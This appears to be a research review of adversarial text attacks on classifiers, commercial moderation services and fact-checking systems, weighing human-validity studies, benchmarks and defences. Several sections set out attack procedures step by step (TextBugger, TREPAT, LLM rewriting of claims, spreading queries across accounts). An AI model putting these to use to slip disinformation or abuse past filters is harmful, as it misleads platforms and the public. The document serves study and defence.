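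Looser constraints do not always make an attack much stronger. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines attacks designed to lower the confidence a language model states in its answers. Lowering the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.4 made the attacks only marginally more effective in most cases, and made especially little difference for GPT-3.5. The test used one set of medical exam questions, chosen because the attacks had been least effective on it, so the result may not hold for models and tasks that are easier to attack.

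## What human readers make of the altered texts

Attack designers usually ask only a few people to check their altered texts. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists two judges for TextFooler, three for BAE, six for PWWS and none for two of the genetic attacks. Each team also mainly tested its own attack, so the results are hard to compare.

### A survey of 378 readers

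Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine attacks on DistilBERT classifiers trained on IMDB, MR and Yelp, and selected 3,168 altered texts that the classifiers misclassified, none longer than 50 words. Of the 378 adults who took part, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited working proficiency.

Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, no two of which were versions of the same text. They labelled each text as positive or negative, rated its clarity, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then read four altered texts, were told how many words had been changed, and tried to identify those words. Finally, they compared the same four texts with their originals.

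The five criteria were validity, suspicion, detection of the changed words, grammar and meaning. The table gives three of the results. The attack by Kuleshov and colleagues is an early greedy one.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers judged it computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic (Wang) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
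| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic (Jia) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers gave 71.86% of the altered texts their original label and mislabelled the other 28% or so. They also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. The rest is ordinary disagreement with the dataset's labels.

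Validity varied widely between attacks. For the top four in the table, it was not significantly lower than for unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, it was barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Both take their replacements from a masked language model, whose suggestions fit the sentence but may change its meaning.

Readers judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but this figure depends on how Dyrmishi and colleagues chose the texts. They selected texts with a range of shares of changed words, up to 40%. In about 63% of the altered texts that readers labelled, the attack had changed more than 20% of the words. Suspicion rose with the share of changed words, so an attack that changes few words would probably arouse less of it. The two genetic attacks never change more than 20% of the words, which may partly explain why the faster one aroused the least suspicion.

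Changing more of a text made it less clear and moved its meaning further from the original, but had no measurable effect on validity. This may be because one badly chosen word can reverse the sentiment of a short text, while many harmless replacements may leave it unchanged.

When participants knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of them, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. When they didn't know the number, they found 45.28% of the changed words in the texts they had judged computer-altered.

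Language skill made little difference to validity, which ranged from 70.7% among native speakers to 72.6% among people with professional English. The professional group judged the largest share of altered texts to be computer-altered, at 64.6%, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited English. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat this as greater accuracy, but they do not report how often each group suspected unaltered texts, so the professional group may simply have been more suspicious of all texts.

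Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors do not make a text look unnatural, but they may have reversed the answers to one question. Readers were asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that it has no errors, yet the paper appears to count "yes" as an error. If so, readers judged 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical to be computer-altered, and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, as one would expect. The same mistake would explain why readers seemed to report fewer errors in heavily altered texts, while LanguageTool found more.

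### What remains of a 90% success rate

If an attack fools a classifier on 90 of 100 reviews, and readers give 71.86% of the 90 altered texts their original label, about 65 of the successes are valid. The count would be 50 at BAE's validity rate and 79 at the improved genetic attack's rate.

In these figures, every mislabelled text counts against the attack, including those that readers would have mislabelled anyway. One rough correction is to divide by the readers' accuracy on unaltered texts. This raises the average validity to 71.86 / 88.78, or about 81%, and the number of valid successes from 65 to 73.

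Multiplying an attack's success rate by the average validity of its altered texts (the share for which readers keep the original label) is only approximate if readers judge a different mix of texts from the one that fooled the classifier. Suppose an attack is tried on 100 reviews, of which 80 are strongly worded and 20 are mixed. It fools the classifier on 70 of the strong reviews and all 20 mixed ones, for a total of 90. Readers keep the original label for 90% of these altered strong reviews (63 texts) and half of the mixed ones (10 texts), so there are 73 valid successes. But a researcher who showed readers equal numbers of strong and mixed reviews would measure a validity of 70% and calculate a valid success rate of 90% × 70% = 63%.

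The multiplication is reliable only if readers see a representative sample of that attack's successes against that classifier. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced their sample across attacks and percentages of words changed, so their averages give only a rough idea of how much of a published success rate would remain.

Requiring the texts to seem natural as well would reduce the number further. On average, 71.9% of the altered texts kept their label and 39.7% passed as human writing. Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report how many did both, but the share must lie between 11.5% and 39.7%, or between 10 and 36 of the 90 successes.

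### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked readers to judge meaning rather than assign labels. They took 100 single-word replacements from each of four attacks on BERT and showed online workers the surrounding words before and after the change. The workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning of the extract. The researchers also presented a separate set of 100 replacements per attack as word pairs without context.

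The wording of the instructions mattered. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context.

A replacement counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5, or "somewhat agree". In context, 24% of TextFooler's replacements were acceptable, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. PWWS's average rating fell from 3.83 for word pairs shown alone to 2.70 in context, whereas TextFooler's fell only from 3.88 to 3.47. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of PWWS's replacements are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word, since such a replacement looks reasonable until the reader sees the sentence.

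An altered text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues require all of them to be acceptable. They estimate the share of texts that qualify as:

share = p(1) × v + p(2) × v² + p(3) × v³ + …

Here p(i) is the share of altered texts with i changed words, and v is the share of single replacements that pass. With v = 0.24, a text with one change passes 24% of the time, one with two changes 5.8%, and one with three 1.4%. The estimate is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. These estimates are the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

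The formula assumes that each replacement in a text is acceptable or not independently of the others. Hauser and colleagues think this favours the attacks, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. But the formula could also underestimate how many texts qualify. If 24% of TextFooler's texts contained only acceptable replacements and the rest contained no acceptable ones, v would still be 0.24, but 24% of the texts would qualify instead of 4%. The ratings are good evidence that most single replacements alter the meaning, but the figures for whole texts are much less certain.

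Chiang and Lee suggest that the ratings were poor because few of the candidate substitutes were synonyms of the original words. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News items, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources and looked them up in WordNet. Counter-fitted vectors supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms of the right sense and 1.01 of a wrong sense per word. When BERT filled in a blank, it supplied only 0.08 of the right sense, or about one for every 12 words attacked. About 27 to 29 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

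Chiang and Lee did not ask readers about these remaining candidates. WordNet is also a strict standard, because a replacement can leave a text's correct label unchanged without being a synonym. The counts therefore show how few true synonyms are available to the attacks, but not how many of the altered texts are invalid.

Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted replacements much more often when word and sentence similarity scores were high, while Chiang and Lee found both scores to be poor filters. The difference probably comes from the words they compared. Hauser and colleagues' sample included many unrelated words from BAE and BERT-Attack, which are easy to detect with word similarity scores. Chiang and Lee also tested whether the scores could tell a synonym of the right sense from one of the wrong sense, which is harder.

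### When people write the attacks

People might choose better replacement words than automated attacks do. To compare the two, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 online workers attack a RoBERTa classifier using 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each attempt they saw the classifier's confidence, and highlighting showed which words influenced it most.

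The online workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews. In an earlier practice task without the rules on meaning and grammar, they had succeeded 86% of the time. Under the full rules, academic researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the online workers.

A separate group of readers then rated the sentiment of each text from 1 to 5. The table compares the workers with four automated attacks on the same reviews. The estimate of valid successes is the product of the two columns before it. The query counts are averages for successful texts that kept their sentiment.

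| Attacker | Success rate | Kept original sentiment | Estimated valid successes | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Faster genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

The human workers preserved the sentiment less often than any of the automated attacks did. The workers could type any word they liked, whereas the automated attacks had to choose words from fixed sources. Some workers may have found that weakening the sentiment was the easiest way to fool the classifier. Only texts that kept their sentiment were rated for naturalness, and in those ratings the workers' successful texts did not differ significantly from those of any automated attack.

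Mozes and colleagues emphasise that people needed only 10.9 queries on average. That figure excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting, which measured the effect of masking each word. Masking every word in an IMDB review of average length takes about 215 queries, so the real total is closer to BAE's 293 than the reported figure is.

BAE's validity is 82% in the study by Mozes and colleagues but 55.4% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Text length is a likely reason. BAE changed an average of 4% of the words in Mozes and colleagues' reviews, and readers could still tell what the critic thought from the rest of each review. The texts in the other survey had at most 50 words, and the attack had often changed at least a quarter of them. Mozes and colleagues also averaged the ratings of three or four readers, which cancels out some individual mistakes, and excluded texts with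 an exactly neutral average.

### How a text can keep its label and lose its meaning

One of the reviews in Mozes and colleagues' study calls a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the particle swarm attack changed it to "deepest". The classifier switched to positive in both cases, but readers gave both versions an average sentiment rating of 1.0, the most negative possible. The rest of the review presumably made the critic's opinion clear, so the label stayed the same even though the substitutions nearly reversed the sentence's meaning.

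This explains most of the apparent disagreement between the studies. The table compares their results for two attacks.

| What researchers measured | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reviews that kept their sentiment (Mozes and colleagues) | 93% | 82% |
| Short texts that kept their label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Average rating for preserved meaning, 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 2.47 | 1.70 |
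| Single replacements that preserved the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | 24% | 3% |
| Texts in which every replacement did so, estimated (Hauser and colleagues) | 4% | 1% |

Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler preserves both the meaning of a text and the label people would give it. The later studies largely support the claim about labels but not the one about meaning. A sentiment label depends on the overall opinion, which a text can express several times. Preserving the meaning of every extract is much harder, because one wrong word can change it.

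An altered text can be easy to read and still say something different from the original. Among the nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, CLARE's texts had the second-highest rating for clarity, at 2.88 out of 4, but tied for the lowest on preserved meaning.

### Programs and language models as judges

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to automate the judging, but automatic scores can differ greatly from human ones. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a contest to fool misinformation detectors, reports that manual scoring found the meaning preserved in only 11% of the altered texts. BLEURT, a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, rated them much higher.

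BLEURT compared long texts sentence by sentence and averaged the results, while people judged each text as a whole. If nine sentences score 1.0 and a tenth scores 0.2, the average is 0.92, even if the tenth contains the main claim. In one example, the attack changed "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". About half of the altered texts the team examined contained this kind of incorrect information.

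*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) notes that automatic measures agree poorly with human judgments, so it used two linguists instead to compare altered texts for meaning and naturalness.

Newer automatic judges seem to do better. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) tested one on altered texts from several attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Its judgments matched people's about as often as people agreed with one another, which was at most 77% of the time. The attacks in this study targeted programs that grade machine-written text, not the kind of classifiers discussed here.

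*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* compared a language model's judgements with those of two people on 150 examples. The question was whether an altered text still meant the same as the original. It reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. If they agree on 82% of the texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. The language model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.634. The model could therefore substitute for either person about as well as the other person could. But these texts were attacks on language models, and the two people often disagreed.

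Neither result shows that a language model can safely replace human readers inside an attack. A search that keeps trying texts until the language model accepts one will tend to find texts that the model should have rejected, as Morris found with sentence encoders. Researchers would still need people to check a sample of the final texts.

### Whether an attacker needs to go unnoticed

All of these studies assume that a good altered text should stay close to its original or look untouched. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the early research, makes the usual argument that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so a practical attack needs changes that preserve grammar and meaning and are hard to notice.

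In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) disagree that alterations must go unnoticed. They argue that researchers mix up several uses of altered texts, such as testing security, explaining a model's decisions and producing extra training data, and that security research should start from what real attackers want. Someone who posts an insult wants the target to understand it, but may not care if it looks odd. Chen and colleagues released Advbench, a collection of datasets for security tasks, and an attack based on simple rules that they report has more practical value than earlier methods.

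Other researchers have adopted parts of this approach. The attacks in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) are designed to make a toxicity detector label a message benign while keeping it just as abusive. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses four Advbench tasks, which cover disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information. But it still grades its altered texts by similarity, fluency and the number of new grammatical errors, as studies of film reviews do.

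Chen and colleagues are right that similarity to the original often doesn't matter, since the people an attacker wants to reach never see the original. But some attackers need text that reads naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a phishing email, which awkward wording can expose, and a fake news story in which an attack had introduced the name "Donald Hobo". They also accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's purpose.

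Misspelled text can still look natural. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online and used them in an attack called ANTHRO. The attack succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and about 91% against RoBERTa. Le and colleagues argue that such spellings arouse less suspicion than invented ones because they resemble what people really write.

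The dispute is therefore mostly about naturalness. An abusive poster can ignore the finding that 60.3% of altered texts look computer-altered, but if readers no longer recognise an insult as an insult, the attack has failed by Chen and colleagues' standard too. Someone spreading a particular rumour needs to preserve more than the label. If the attack changes a false story about an athlete into one about a maid, the story may still be false, but it is no longer the one the attacker wanted to spread.

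## Tests on commercial services and misinformation detectors

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on classifiers they had trained or downloaded. A real attacker is more likely to face a company's service or a platform's filter, whose design is secret and whose owner can block repeated queries.

### Sentiment and toxicity services

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, attacked nine online services that rate the sentiment of a text and three that detect toxic comments. Their attack is score-based:

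1. The attacker submits each sentence of the text separately and starts with the one that scores highest for the original label.
2. The attacker ranks the words of that sentence by deletion, as TextFooler does.
3. For the most important word, the attacker tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a similar-looking character or a neighbouring key, and replacing the whole word with a close neighbour in a vector space.
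4. The attacker keeps the change that lowers the score most and moves to the next word. The attack ends when the label changes, or fails if a sentence encoder's similarity score drops to 0.8.

Slightly altering "Unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak" in one film review changed Amazon's classification from 100% negative to 89% positive. The table shows results for four of the sentiment services, tested on IMDB reviews, and the three toxicity services, tested on Wikipedia comments. The last column shows results after Li and colleagues ran the altered texts through a Microsoft spelling checker.

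| Service | Accuracy before attack | Success rate | Words changed | Success after spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud (sentiment) | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson (sentiment) | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure (sentiment) | 89.6% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 75.3% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Google Perspective (toxicity) | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
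| ParallelDots (toxicity) | 72.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Aylien (toxicity) | 74.5% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 42.7% |

On the short sentences of MR, the attack's success rate ranged from 86.9% to 98.8% across the nine sentiment services. Some of these services were inaccurate even without an attack. ParallelDots, for example, labelled only 54.5% of the unaltered MR sentences correctly, so a high success rate against it means less than a high success rate against Perspective.

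The results tables give the time each attack took, but not the number of queries or texts. An attack on Perspective took 103 seconds on average. Based on the steps above, a 32-word sentence would probably need about 33 queries for the ranking and roughly five more for each word changed, far fewer than most of the searches in earlier sections used.

Because most of the changes were misspellings, readers labelled the altered texts almost as accurately as the originals (94.9% compared with 95.5%), and a spelling checker made the attack much less effective. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, however, so an attacker who expects a spelling checker can use those instead.

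Li and colleagues also sent the services texts that they had crafted to fool their own classifiers. These transfer attacks fooled Perspective between 23.1% and 38.1% of the time, depending on the classifier used to craft them, compared with 60.1% for attacks that queried Perspective directly.

### Labels only, and the price of a query

Liu and colleagues tested HQA-Attack, their label-only attack, on the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. They used 100 MR sentences of at least 20 words and allowed 350 queries per sentence. They compared the quality of the altered texts rather than the success rates. On Google Cloud, HQA-Attack's texts had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals, compared with 0.76 for TextHoaxer, the next best attack. The two attacks changed almost the same share of words, 7.12% for HQA-Attack and 7.18% for TextHoaxer, but HQA-Attack does not directly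 optimise this measure. The results on Alibaba Cloud were similar.

A limit on the number of such queries is a stronger barrier than their price, which is low. At Li and Yang's 2022 estimate of $0.50 to $1 per 1,000 queries, 350 queries would cost at most about $0.35. A service built on a language model need not cost more. A 2026 study discussed below lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens. If a token averages four characters, 1,000 texts of 500 characters contain 125,000 tokens and cost about $0.63, plus the cost of the instructions and the answers.

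Unlike results on a published model, results on commercial services also go out of date, because a company can replace the model behind its service without notice, and then nobody can repeat the test. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. The 100% success rate against Amazon therefore applies to a version from 2018 and gives little indication of how the service would respond now.

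### A benchmark for credibility classifiers

Misinformation detectors are a natural target because people who spread false stories have a reason to look for wording that gets past them. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, give the example of a false alarm that begins "Radioactive dust approaching after fire". If a platform blocks it, whoever wrote it might replace "approaching" with "coming". Similar messages circulated in a misinformation campaign in Poland in 2020, but the researchers invented the altered version as an illustration.

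BODEGA is a benchmark for comparing attacks on the same misinformation detectors. Each of its four tasks has two categories, credible and non-credible.

| Task | What the classifier reads | Training texts | Texts to attack | Non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole news article | 60,235 | 400 | 50.0% |
| Propaganda recognition | One sentence from a news article | 12,675 | 416 | 29.4% |
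| Fact checking | A claim and relevant evidence | 172,763 | 405 | 51.3% |
| Rumour detection | A Twitter thread | 8,694 | 415 | 32.7% |

Przybyła and colleagues tested attacks on a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and two versions of Google's open language model Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. As with Llama 3 in the tests of greedy search, a larger model was not necessarily harder to fool.

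Validity is harder to judge in the news task than for film reviews because of how the articles are labelled. An article counts as non-credible if journalists rated its outlet as hyperpartisan, so its label stays the same however badly an attack damages the text. A reader who sees only the article may not be able to tell which label is correct, before or after the attack.

### How the BODEGA score works

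BODEGA grades each altered text by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = confusion × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. BLEURT, the program whose ratings differed greatly from people's in the OpenFact test, measures similarity of meaning. Character similarity is based on the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

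Przybyła and colleagues give the example of a 131-character sentence that begins "Despite the hysteria of the left". The LSTM correctly labelled it propaganda with 94.76% certainty. BERT-Attack tried 26 versions before it found that changing "Despite" to "Given" made the LSTM label it non-propaganda, with 54.65% certainty.

Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six character edits. The sentence is 131 characters long, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or 0.95. If BLEURT rated the similarity of meaning at 0.80 (a figure chosen for illustration), the score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, where the 1 means that the label changed. If the label had not changed, the score would be 0.

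Przybyła and colleagues consider this a good example because the meaning changes little. But "despite" introduces an obstacle and "given" a reason, so the logic of the sentence changes. The sentence still contains the loaded word "hysteria", and a reader would probably still call it propaganda.

With the combined score, evaluators don't have to set a maximum number of changed words, which would mean different things for a sentence and a news article. But very different attacks can get the same score. An attack that succeeds on 90% of texts with an average quality of 0.5 scores 0.45, and so does one that succeeds on 50% with an average quality of 0.9. Przybyła and colleagues therefore made it possible to examine the score's three parts separately.

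### The CheckThat! 2024 contest

In 2024, teams competed to attack credibility classifiers in InCrediblAE, a task in the annual CheckThat! contests. Some teams changed characters, for example by writing 0 for O, some replaced words with a language model's suggestions, and some did both. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* reports that the best entries replaced words one after another. One of them, BeamAttack, used beam search and came close to the highest score. Only one team asked a generative language model for rewrites, and its results were disappointing.

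The OpenFact team combined existing attacks. It ran GSWSE and TextFooler in sequence, the combination that Chen and colleagues compared with OASIS, and it also ran a genetic algorithm on texts where an attack called BAm2 had failed. Adding a second attack does not make the altered texts more faithful to the originals, and texts where the first attack failed may need more damaging changes.

Human judges rated the texts much less favourably than the automatic score did. The contest's manual evaluation found that word replacement often changed the meaning of a whole phrase and made the text useless to an attacker, which is consistent with OpenFact's own manual scoring. A team could do well in the contest with texts that few people would accept. Some entries also used several thousand queries to produce one text, which a platform would probably notice.

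### Asking a language model for rewrites

A generative language model can change several words together, so a replacement does not have to fit into an otherwise unchanged sentence. In PromptAttack, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, the attacker instructs a language model to alter a text so that the same model misclassifies it. The instructions specify the kind of change, such as replacing at most two words. The method does not work against a content filter that the attacker cannot instruct, such as one that is not a generative model.

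*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* introduces TREPAT, which separates the model that rewrites the text from the victim:

1. The attacker divides the text into sentences or shorter phrases, because small language models tend to leave out parts of long passages.
2. A language model rewrites each piece. The researchers tried six instructions, including requests to paraphrase, simplify, or make the style more formal.
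3. A program compares each rewrite with the original and splits it into separate changes.
4. The attacker applies these changes in different combinations, using beam search to keep the five versions that lower the victim's score for the original label most.
5. If no combination works, the language model rewrites the best version so far, and the attacker repeats the process.

For example, Gemma rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". This makes three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". Applying one or more of them gives 2³ − 1 = 7 possible altered sentences, and a single change may be enough to fool the classifier. An attack that replaces one word at a time could not turn "is resulting in" into "has caused".

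The researchers allowed 50 queries per text because they estimate that social media platforms let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. They report that TREPAT did better than word replacement under this limit, especially on long news articles. BERT-Attack would use up its queries ranking the words of a long article, so for a fairer comparison they also tested a version that picks words in random order.

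TREPAT's access to the victim classifier is less realistic than its query budget. Its beam search needs the classifier's score for each version of the text, but a platform that accepts or removes a post reveals only the decision.

### Rewriting claims to fool fact-checking systems

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, April 2026) attacked four systems that look up evidence for a claim and then judge whether it is true. The attack used only the systems' decisions and was allowed up to ten queries per text. The four systems were Perplexity's Sonar, a commercial language model with live web search; Verifact and ICL, research systems that combine Google search with a language model; and ClaimBuster, an older system that looks for matching words in its sources.

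The attack uses GPT-4o to rewrite the claim. Two similarity programs, a smaller model, and GPT-4o itself then check that the rewrite is fluent and makes the same assertion. If the rewrite fails a check or the fact-checking system still gives the right answer, GPT-4o reads the record of past attempts and revises the instructions for the next one.

The test used 500 political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The table shows the success rates, where "best word-level attack" means the most successful of TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and CLARE.

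| System | Accuracy before attack | Best word-level attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

The success rates seem to cover only the claims that each system judged correctly before the attack. Perplexity judged 431 of the 500 claims correctly, so 86 successes would give a rate of 19.95%. Bethany and colleagues put the cost of using GPT-4o at $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, which works out to roughly $1.50 to $2.50 per success against Perplexity.

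The rewriting and word-replacement attacks had different access, which makes the large apparent gap between them hard to interpret. The word-level attacks need scores, which these systems do not return, so the researchers ran them against a surrogate classifier and transferred the results. They were also limited to ten queries. If that limit applied to the surrogate, TextFooler could not have finished ranking the words of a typical claim, which is about 100 characters long.

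Bethany and colleagues cite the version with fixed instructions as evidence that most of the advantage comes from rewriting rather than from direct access. But that version also queries the fact-checking system directly and can try ten rewrites. A better test would give the same access to a label-only word-replacement attack such as LimeAttack or PivotAttack, both of which have been tested with budgets of 100 queries.

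ClaimBuster often answered that it did not have enough information, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer in their 97% figure. That answer might satisfy someone spreading a false claim, but ClaimBuster had not declared the claim true.

### Whether the rewrites keep their meaning

Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the original claims and harder to read. They often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Such hedging is a problem for validity because it can change whether a claim is true. "The tax raised food prices" may be false, while "the tax might have contributed to higher food prices" may be defensible. A fact-checking system that gives different answers to these two claims has not necessarily made a mistake.

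The automatic checks may miss such shifts. Bethany and colleagues set their similarity thresholds using three people's judgements of 200 pairs of claims. Those pairs did not come from the attack, and the team left human evaluation of the actual rewrites for later work. GPT-4o also judges its own rewrites, although the two similarity programs are a partial safeguard. The 20% to 40% success rates against the three newer systems are therefore upper estimates of valid success, as TextFooler's were before people evaluated its texts.

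BODEGA's score would instead be too low for these texts. Turning a claim into its successful rewrite took 70 to 86 edits on average, so the character similarity would be only about 0.45. Even a rewrite with the same meaning would get less than half of the maximum score. BODEGA therefore favours attacks that change a few letters or words, although a false story can still do harm when it is reworded.

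The results will also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now several generations old, so a current model might write better attacks. The fact-checking systems change too. Perplexity searches the live web, so its answer to a claim can change when new pages appear, even if the model stays the same.

### Simplifying claims before checking them

Because many successful rewrites were long and complicated, Bethany and colleagues tried a defence in which GPT-4o simplifies each claim before it reaches the fact-checking system. The attack's success rate fell from 30.35% to 10.57% against ICL, from 40.34% to 20.77% against Verifact, and from 19.95% to 10.43% against Perplexity. The attack still succeeded 58.28% of the time against ClaimBuster.

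These results cover only altered claims, and a simplifier could also introduce errors into ordinary ones. The researchers seem to have applied the simplifier to rewrites that had already fooled the undefended systems. An attacker who queried a defended system could look for rewrites that still work after simplification, so the real benefit is probably smaller than the measured one.

### Limiting queries and detecting replaced words

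A platform can make direct attacks much slower by limiting submissions. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, which would take 23 days at 50 submissions a day. The rewriting attack needs at most ten and could finish on the first day. A transfer attack needs only one submission, so a limit does not slow it down. An attacker with many accounts could also get around the limit by spreading the queries among them.

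Defenders can instead try to recognise an altered text when it arrives. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a published language model that has already learned to spot words that another model has replaced. Their method, from March 2026, needs no examples of attacks and no access to the inside of the classifier:

1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word or part of a word, the probability that something has replaced the original.
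2. The defender masks the five most suspicious ones.
3. The defender queries the classifier with the text as it arrived and with the masked version.
4. If the score for the first predicted label changes by more than about 0.3, the defender treats the text as an attack.

In one example, an attack made BERT label a sports item as science and technology with a score of 0.63. Masking raised the score for sport to 0.98, so the score for science and technology fell by at least 0.61. Masking five odd-looking words in an ordinary news item usually changes the score much less.

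Zhu and colleagues tested the method on AG News, IMDB and Yelp against the attacks TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues. At a false-alarm rate of 10% on ordinary texts, the method detected 96.3% to 100% of the altered ones. A perplexity-based detector caught 13.9% to 69.5%. Processing 2,444 news items took 35 seconds, about half of which was spent querying the classifier.

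A 10% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem on a large platform. Suppose one in 1,000 posts is an attack. Out of 100,000 posts, the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,990 ordinary posts, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. The platform would have to choose a stricter threshold, which would miss more attacks.

The test also covered only word-replacement attacks on BERT, and these were not designed to avoid the detector. An attacker who knew about ELECTRA could discard any replacement that ELECTRA flagged. Rewriting whole sentences may also be harder to detect than replacing words. The successful rewrites by Bethany and colleagues had an average perplexity of 73 to 111, compared with 207 for the original claims, which means their wording was more predictable to a language model than that of the human-written originals.

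### Training on unrealistic attacks

Defenders can also add altered texts to a classifier's training data, but realistic ones take longer to produce. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether faster, unrealistic attacks are an adequate substitute. The unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and the realistic ones were TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms. In these tests, TextFooler took 4.7 times as long as DeepWordBug to produce a text.

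DistilBERT was trained for one pass through ordinary texts and four more through altered texts. The table shows the share of attacked texts that the classifier still labelled correctly.

| Dataset and attack | No altered texts | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
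| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
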